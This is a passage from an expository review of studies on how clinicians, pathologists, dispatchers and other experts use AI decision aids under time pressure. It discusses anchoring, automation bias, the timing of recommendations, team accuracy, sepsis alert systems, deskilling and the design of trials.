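| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Without an aid, the clinicians were right about 55% of the time, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.80 gives 2.2 to 1, or 69%. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

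Information with a recommendation clearly beat no aid, and information alone did not. The recommendation may not be what made the difference, because the interval for the direct comparison of the two displays, in the last row of the table, includes 1. Information alone could still be a large help that 34 clinicians were too few to reveal, since its interval reaches 1.98. Nobody saw a recommendation without the information, so the study can't show how well a recommendation would work by itself.

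The scoring for brain surgery also has a weakness, because it counted whatever the patient's own doctors had done as correct. A clinician who spotted a mistake by those doctors would have been marked wrong. For blood transfusions, two physicians reviewed each patient's chart to decide who had needed one.

### Deciding before the examination

In about half of the decisions, the clinician gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and vital signs but before hearing the examination findings. Clinicians later changed their answer in only 11% of decisions. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which a recommendation was coming, the clinician had answered and moved on to the next patient before it appeared.

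This fits the recognition-primed decision model and also shows the risk of acting on the first few cues. The clinicians answered early even though the early cues were a poor guide, and an accuracy of 55% is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The researchers deliberately picked borderline patients, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate these clinicians are in their ordinary work. Some of the first answers may have been provisional, since changing one took a single click.

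Waiting seems to have improved accuracy only when clinicians had information to look at. With no aid, answers settled during the recording were right 56% of the time and those settled after it 55%. With the information display, the earlier answers were right 55% of the time and the later ones 65%. The clinicians chose when to answer, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, but this is what one would expect if the display helped people who used it to check their first impression.

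Clinicians who had already given a right answer rarely abandoned it when a wrong recommendation appeared, doing so in only two of 31 decisions. Those who had given a wrong answer changed to the right one somewhat more often when a correct recommendation appeared, in 15 of 66 decisions. Clinicians who had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared were right six times and wrong six times.

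Accuracy was eight or nine percentage points higher with recommendations than with no aid, and these corrections explain only about three of those points. Answers settled before any recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for information alone, although the two displays were the same until then. Some of that gap arises because wrong answers that clinicians later corrected no longer count as early answers, but adding those 15 answers back would lower the 64% only to about 61%. The rest could be chance, or clinicians may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation. Either way, the experiment is weaker evidence for recommendations than the odds ratio of 1.80 suggests.

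Eighteen of the clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". The clinicians had fewer worries about the information display, which one surgical resident called "pretty objective", though another warned that it could emphasize the wrong fact.

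### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one encounters and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, so people stop once they reach a plausible answer, and they stop sooner when short of time. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

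Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express anchoring as a formula. Using the same weights of evidence as for the unidentified aircraft, it becomes

total = γ × starting view + α × evidence + β × advice

Someone who weighs everything properly has γ, α and β all equal to 1. Anchoring on the advice raises β above 1, and clinging to a first impression raises γ above 1. Suppose a doctor starts at 0, a patient's signs count −3 towards a transfusion, and a program's advice counts +2. The proper total is −1, or odds of 2 to 1 against. If the doctor gives the advice double weight (β = 2), the total is +1, or odds of 2 to 1 in favour.

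To test whether time weakens anchoring, Rastogi and colleagues had 47 lay people predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start. In 8 of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases that participants had learned enough to judge for themselves. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time under both time limits. Extra time therefore helped people reject wrong predictions in cases they knew enough to judge.

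Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, seem to have found the opposite. Their participants, also non-experts, worked on spatial puzzles and estimates of quantity. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. Those with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. As Mastrianni and colleagues point out, anchoring can explain both results. People with little time stay close to the first answer, which was the AI's prediction in one experiment and their own in the other. The trauma clinicians behaved like Cao's participants, keeping 51 of the 66 wrong answers that a correct recommendation contradicted.

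### The cost of answering first

If people stick to the first answer they encounter, a designer could require them to commit to their own answer before they see any advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy and time in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024). In their main experiment, 316 lay people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules. Some worked against countdown clocks. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for the second-best.

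| Condition | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, no advice | 86 | 0.66 | – |
| No clock, advice first | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| No clock, own answer first | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Clock, no advice | 44 | 0.51 | – |
| Clock, advice first | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Clock, own answer first | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

Without time pressure, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle and scored about the same, although they followed more of the poor advice. They presumably made up for this by following more of the good advice too. At these speeds, someone would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first and about 22 if they answered first.

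Whether people should see the advice before or after giving their own answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. When many patients with minor injuries are waiting, getting through a third more of them could justify some extra errors. For a decision to send a crew into a building, following bad advice 59% of the time instead of 44% could outweigh any gain in speed. The better order may also depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis, people who tended to follow poor advice scored about 70% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they answered first, compared with 55% when they saw the advice first.

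Answering first also helps outside puzzles. Trainee teachers who judged classroom problems before seeing an AI's advice were harder to mislead, according to *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. But trainees and puzzle-solvers have to work out a first answer, whereas an experienced captain or surgeon often has one within seconds. For experts, much of the extra time would go to recording the answer, by clicking a box or filling in a field. A system could avoid that step by treating the captain's first radio order as the answer.

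### Pathologists with ten seconds

Few researchers have tested experts under a deadline. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on some of the others.

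Without the AI, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when there was no countdown and 15.3 when there was one. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The AI clearly helped overall. The countdown also seemed to reduce accuracy less when the experts had the AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

A common measure of how far advice moves people is the weight of advice:

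w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert ends at 30%, the expert has given the AI's estimate a weight (w) of 0.5. Using a statistical model based on the same idea, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts gave the AI a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. They interpret the increase as stronger anchoring under time pressure.

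Part of the increase could be good sense. If an expert's errors and an AI's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of

w = vₑ / (vₑ + vₐ)

where vₑ is the variance of the expert's errors and vₐ that of the AI's. Hurrying makes the expert less accurate but doesn't affect the AI, so the best weight rises. Suppose the AI's typical error is the same size as that of an unhurried expert. The best weight is then 0.50 without the countdown. With it, the expert's errors are larger by a factor of 15.3/13.6, and the best weight is about 0.56. That increase is nearly as large as the one the researchers observed. The better evidence of bias is that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though not as far.

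Pathologists also need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, because one kind of DNA test is unreliable below that level. On this question, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Among 560 estimates made with its help, experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 38, or 7%, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 29. The harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but that comparison is rough because there were so few cases. Some of the 38 harmful switches would probably have happened without any AI, because experts don't always repeat their own judgments. The air traffic controllers, for example, rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions. A group that repeated the task unaided would have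 shown how many such switches happen without AI.

The deadline also made the pathologists more open to AI estimates that differed from their own. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), on the same kind of task, reports that pathologists relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own earlier one, and that time pressure weakened this preference. The trauma clinicians, by contrast, mostly kept their answers when a recommendation contradicted them. This may be because many of them had committed to an answer seconds before seeing the recommendation, while the pathologists had given their own estimates two weeks earlier and saw the AI's estimate as soon as they returned to the task.

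More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but experience protects only partly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The effects were much larger than in the trauma experiment, and they show what can happen when experts trust an aid before making up their own minds.

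### One recommendation or several options

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six patients with complicated sepsis, and five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand. The experiment did not test time pressure, but the physicians took a median of 106 seconds per patient.

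The researchers expected that less directive advice would protect physicians from the AI's mistakes. They randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one patient without AI.

| Format | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
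| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the options to avoid. No format differed significantly from having no AI, although the single recommendation came close. In 1988 Klein and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would ignore aids that offer options, or do worse with them. Here physicians did about as well with the options to consider as with no AI.

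Surprisingly, physicians did best with a recommendation, even though it was usually not the best treatment. They often used it as a starting point. When the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more fluid, and these adjusted plans were far more likely to be the best choice than plans further away. Several physicians said the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and most of these had seen a single recommendation. Those who saw several options complained that the options conflicted. Still, physicians moved towards the exact treatment recommended about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

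This experiment counts against the idea that a longer list of options leaves experts freer to think. It doesn't test evaluative AI or a display of evidence like the Navy's, because none of the formats gave reasons for and against a treatment. Evidence can also be slow to use. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians, junior clinicians used an aid's charts to organise and speed up their analysis, while senior clinicians spent extra time checking the aid's logic against their own. Such checking is a good habit on a hospital ward, but a senior doctor may not have time for it in an emergency.

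### When an aid should speak

The evidence supports showing key facts as soon as they arrive. People decide early, and once they have an answer, a new fact has to change their minds as well as inform them. The display should show only a few facts and mark what is still unknown. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest marking unknowns because their own display left out findings that the team had not yet collected, which could make an incomplete picture look complete.

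A recommendation is harder to time. Waiting lets the AI use more information, but more people will have settled on an answer by then. In the trauma experiment, the recommendations were right 75% of the time and appeared before the clinician had moved on in 67% of decisions. Correct advice therefore reached the clinician in half of all decisions, and wrong advice in 17%. If an earlier recommendation had been right only 65% of the time but had reached the clinician in 90% of decisions, correct advice would have reached them in about 59% of decisions and wrong advice in about 32%. The earlier recommendation would also have reached more people before they had formed their own answer, when they are easiest to sway in either direction.

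When an experienced person faces a familiar kind of emergency, it is usually better for the aid to withhold its recommendation until that person has given an order, and then to give a warning only if the order looks dangerous. Deciding first helps protect the expert from bad advice. The warning should state the fact that conflicts with the order. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which people agreed with an AI more when it told them what to do than when it stated its findings neutrally. Firm instructions therefore suit cases where the aid is very reliable or where hesitation is the greatest danger.

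An aid should give its recommendation first when the person has no good initial answer. The small-town chiefs at the burning oil tank had none, and neither does a new medic facing an unfamiliar injury. Waiting for them to commit to an answer would take time and might leave them stuck on a bad one. The aid should also go first when nobody is making a decision and the patient is getting worse.

### A trial that could separate the views

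None of these experiments compares information with recommendations among seasoned experts who face a real deadline. Such a trial would need four groups: no aid, information alone, a recommendation alone, and both. In the two groups given recommendations, some people would see them at the start and others only after giving their first order. The cases should include familiar emergencies as well as the borderline ones that researchers prefer, and the aid should be wrong about as often as it would be in real use. The score should account for delay and give more weight to the worst mistakes.

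Such a trial is feasible. If 60% of decisions are correct with one kind of aid and 66% with another, researchers need about 1,000 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four groups would need about 170 clinicians in total, each making 24 decisions, and more if some clinicians are much better than others. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 228 clinicians.

Measuring only accuracy would mostly test the results standard. To test a reasoning match, the researchers could give two groups of experts the same recommendations, using cues that experts rely on to support them in one group and equally accurate cues that experts don't use in the other. If the first group caught more of the wrong recommendations, that would show that familiar reasons help experts catch errors. To test priority matching, some cases should depend on priorities instead of facts, and the aid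 should share the clinician's priorities in half of those cases. A day later, the clinicians could judge whether they still stood by each decision, without knowing which aid they had used.

The hardest test for sensemaking would come after the first decision, when the patient's condition changed in a way the aid had not predicted and the screen went blank. Clinicians who had seen the evidence should then notice the change sooner and adapt better than those who had seen only a recommendation. If they did not, the time they had spent on the evidence would be hard to justify.

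## What happens when experts and aids work together in service

In service, an expert and an aid work on the same cases for months or years, so their accuracy as a pair is what matters. It depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and an aid does so 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%, of cases. Someone who always picked the correct answer when they disagreed would then be right 97% of the time. But if the aid fails only where the expert does, both are wrong in 15% of cases, and the pair can be right at most 85% of the time, no better than the aid alone.

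An aid built to resemble experts will tend to be wrong about the same fires as a captain because it relies on the same cues. A less accurate aid could be more useful if it is wrong about different fires. If an aid is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of the expert's, the pair could reach 95%. This calculation applies only to questions of fact, so a medic who disagrees with an aid about whose life to put first hasn't caught an error.

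People and AI seem to make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out.

Defenders of a reasoning match can reply that a person must also be able to tell which answer is better. In the example with independent errors, the expert and the aid disagree in 29% of cases, and the aid is right in 17 of every 29 disagreements. Someone who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would be right 82.5% of the time overall, which is worse than the aid alone. To outperform the aid, the person has to pick the right answer in more than 59% of disagreements.

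Experts might find it easier to choose correctly when they disagree with an aid if its reasons are familiar. Suppose an expert and an aid with unfamiliar reasoning are both wrong in 3% of cases, and the expert picks the right answer in 65% of their disagreements. The pair is then right about 87% of the time. A second aid is just as accurate but reasons more like the expert, so both are wrong in 7% of cases. If its mistakes are easy to spot and the expert picks correctly in 90% of disagreements, the pair is right about 91% of the time. An aid that reasons like the expert can therefore produce a better team, even though the additional shared errors lower the pair's maximum possible accuracy from 97% to 93%.

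### Alerts for emergency dispatchers

When someone's heart stops at home, a dispatcher who recognises this over the phone can tell the caller to start chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. It processed about 169,000 calls, including 1,110 confirmed arrests. It identified 85.0% of the arrests, while the dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, identified 77.5%.

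For 16 months, whenever the program detected a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes in both cases, although the alert typically appeared 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

Both rates are well above 77.5% because the trial compared only arrests that the program had detected, which were probably the easier ones. With rates this high, even following every alert would have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the ten-point gain that Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

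The dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, because about 82% of them were false. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, which is about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Obeying every alert makes sense only if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance and a doctor unnecessarily. Many people would accept that trade-off, but a service with few doctors on duty might not.

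The program was better than the dispatchers at detecting arrests, but it raised more false alarms. It was a good aid by its detection rate, yet the dispatchers who used it barely changed what they did.

### Teams compared with their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

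The loss occurred when teams chose between set options, as in most emergency decisions, but not when they created something such as a text or an image. Teams did better than either partner alone when the people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

Two tasks from one set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show the pattern. The last column gives the accuracy the team could have reached if the errors were independent and the team had always picked the better answer.

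| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no sound basis for overruling the program. If this is right, an aid should help most where the expert is already strong, such as a captain at an ordinary house fire, as long as the aid makes different mistakes from the expert. However, few of these experiments resembled a fire, and many participants were online workers or students.

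The results are less encouraging where AI alone outperforms the expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial in which physicians working through written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and doctors would lose more by wrongly overruling a stronger one.

One remedy is to divide the work between the expert and the aid instead of having both answer the same question. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain could be due to chance. A large Swedish trial of breast screening provides stronger evidence. AI sorted the scans by risk, then two radiologists read each of the riskiest scans and one read each of the others. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with the usual two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The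 trial had no group read by AI alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's performance. Radiologists can also postpone reading a scan, so the trial didn't test decisions as urgent as a fire officer's.

Later work has questioned whether the experiments gave people a fair chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which people were told the correct answers.

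This feedback seems to matter most when the AI also gives explanations. Teams given explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than their better member. Teams given both did 0.30 better, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. People may need feedback to tell good explanations from bad ones. No study randomly assigned feedback, so the studies with feedback could have differed in other ways. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) still describe teams that do better than either member alone as rare.

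Such feedback is hard to arrange at a fire but easier for dispatchers. Blomberg and colleagues matched every alert to a national register of cardiac arrests for their analysis. A service could do the same and tell each dispatcher a few days later which alerts had been for real cardiac arrests.

### Two sepsis warnings

An aid can unintentionally pick up experts' blind spots. In 2018 Epic, a hospital records company, released a program to warn of sepsis. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, that fell to 63% when testers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. One of the program's inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, so it was partly detecting doctors' own suspicion, and it was most accurate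 once they already suspected sepsis and least needed a warning.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays in which Epic's program caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alarms were correct. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

Staff responded very differently to TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University. Its developers worked with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start. After feedback from staff, they made one version send alerts only after a sign of organ trouble. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that across five hospitals, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of some 31,600 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases.

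Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (uncertainty range 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. This compares quick responses with slow ones, so it doesn't show how patients would have fared without TREWS. Response times were also not randomized, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster on well-staffed wards, where patients do better anyway.

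Comparing the two systems suggests that involving staff in the design helps, but the systems also differed in their training data, what they were built to predict and how much support the hospitals gave them. TREWS alerts seem to have been right more often, which would be reason enough for staff to take them more seriously.

Greater accuracy has not solved the problem of false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits. It predicted sepsis better than the first version at all four health systems, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. But at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare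 organisations were still using the first.

Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened in real care. One was a randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, where staff, unlike the Danish dispatchers, changed what they did. With alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% without.

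### Skill after long use

An aid that improves today's decisions can weaken the skill people need when it fails. Expert intuition depends on valid cues and on practice with good feedback, and an aid can take away the practice. If an infection alert always sounds before a nurse starts to worry, she never finds out whether she would have noticed the infection herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest moments with less practice.

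The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced endoscopists in Poland found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived. Once they were using it routinely, their rate in examinations without it was 22.4%. Another team had found that doctors' eyes travel less over the picture when software marks it for them, which may explain the drop.

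A before-and-after comparison can't establish what caused a change, since the patients or the workload may also have changed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

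| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using the software for other patients, and that any loss of skill fades once the software is gone. That would be reassuring if a hospital withdrew an aid for good, but less so if the aid broke down on a busy night, when people had been relying on it until that moment.

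The Norwegian study also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had practiced for an average of 17 more months. If that practice would normally have improved their detection, an unchanged result could conceal some loss.

Other studies suggest that doctors learn from the software. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after it arrived and found that their detection without it held steady, with the best detectors improving faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal", although three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and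 colleagues, 2025) looked back at six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with the software later did better on their own than those trained conventionally. With only six people, differences in talent could easily explain the result.

The same software could have both effects. A trainee who sees a box appear around a flat, pale growth learns what such growths look like. An experienced doctor already knows, and may start waiting for the box instead of searching. If so, aids should build skill early in a career and put it at risk later, but no study has tested this directly.

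Colonoscopy is rarely urgent, and the closest evidence from urgent work is about pilots. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. These tasks are closer to a fire captain's work than moving the controls is. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, so it can't show how much skill the 16 pilots had lost.

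How much a loss of skill matters depends on when the aid fails. In the Danish trial, overloaded servers kept the program from processing a quarter of all calls. Suppose dispatchers are right 80% of the time if they never have an aid, 90% while one is working, and 70% during an outage because they are out of practice. With outages on a quarter of calls, they are right 85% of the time overall, so the aid still seems worthwhile. But if a mistake during an outage does more than three times the usual harm, perhaps because a storm has brought down the network and filled the hospitals, the aid increases the total harm.

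### Measuring people who change

In trials of decision aids, unlike most drug trials, one patient's treatment can affect the next patient, because the same dispatcher or doctor handles both and their behaviour changes as they use the aid. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of such aids and found that only 51 dealt with this change.

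They separate four effects. Suppose that the share of cardiac arrests dispatchers recognise after a year depends on their history with an aid, as in these invented figures:

| Past year | Aid on this call? | Arrests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | No | 78% |
| Without the aid | Yes, for the first time | 86% |
| With the aid | Yes | 82% |
| With the aid | No | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here +8 points. The habituation effect is what a year of use does to that gain, here −4, perhaps because dispatchers have grown tired of false alarms. The overall effect of adopting the aid is the sum of the two:

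overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

That comes to +4. The skilling effect, which compares people who lose the aid after a year with people who never had it, is −4 here. A trial that reported only the overall effect would not show the fading benefit or the lost skill.

Trials like the Danish one, which randomise each call, can get even the overall effect wrong. Every dispatcher in such a trial has the aid on about half of the calls. If habituation and loss of skill are proportional to use, dispatchers will recognise 84% of arrests with the aid and 76% without it. The trial will show a gain of 8 points, twice what the service would get by adopting the aid. A trial can also make the aid look less useful than it is, if dispatchers learn from the alerts to recognise arrests by themselves and so improve on the calls without alerts too. Blomberg and colleagues list this as a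 possible weakness of their own trial.

Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of calls. Some would always have the aid and some never would. Others would start using it at different times, and the rest would begin with it and lose it at different times. Comparing these groups month by month gives estimates of all four effects, but they are less precise because each comparison uses only some of the people. A trial divided into 12 months would need at least 24 dispatchers to put one in each group, and far more for useful estimates.

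The method assumes that dispatchers don't influence one another, though they may sit side by side in a control room. A service could avoid this problem by randomising whole control rooms, but it would then need many more dispatchers. The method also assumes that the aid stays the same throughout the trial, although developers now replace leading AI models within months.

Loss of skill is easier to measure in a simulator. A fire service could switch the aid off in randomly chosen drills and compare each officer's decisions with those the officer made before the aid arrived. It would have to record the earlier decisions at the time, because a few years later it may have no officers left who have worked without an aid.
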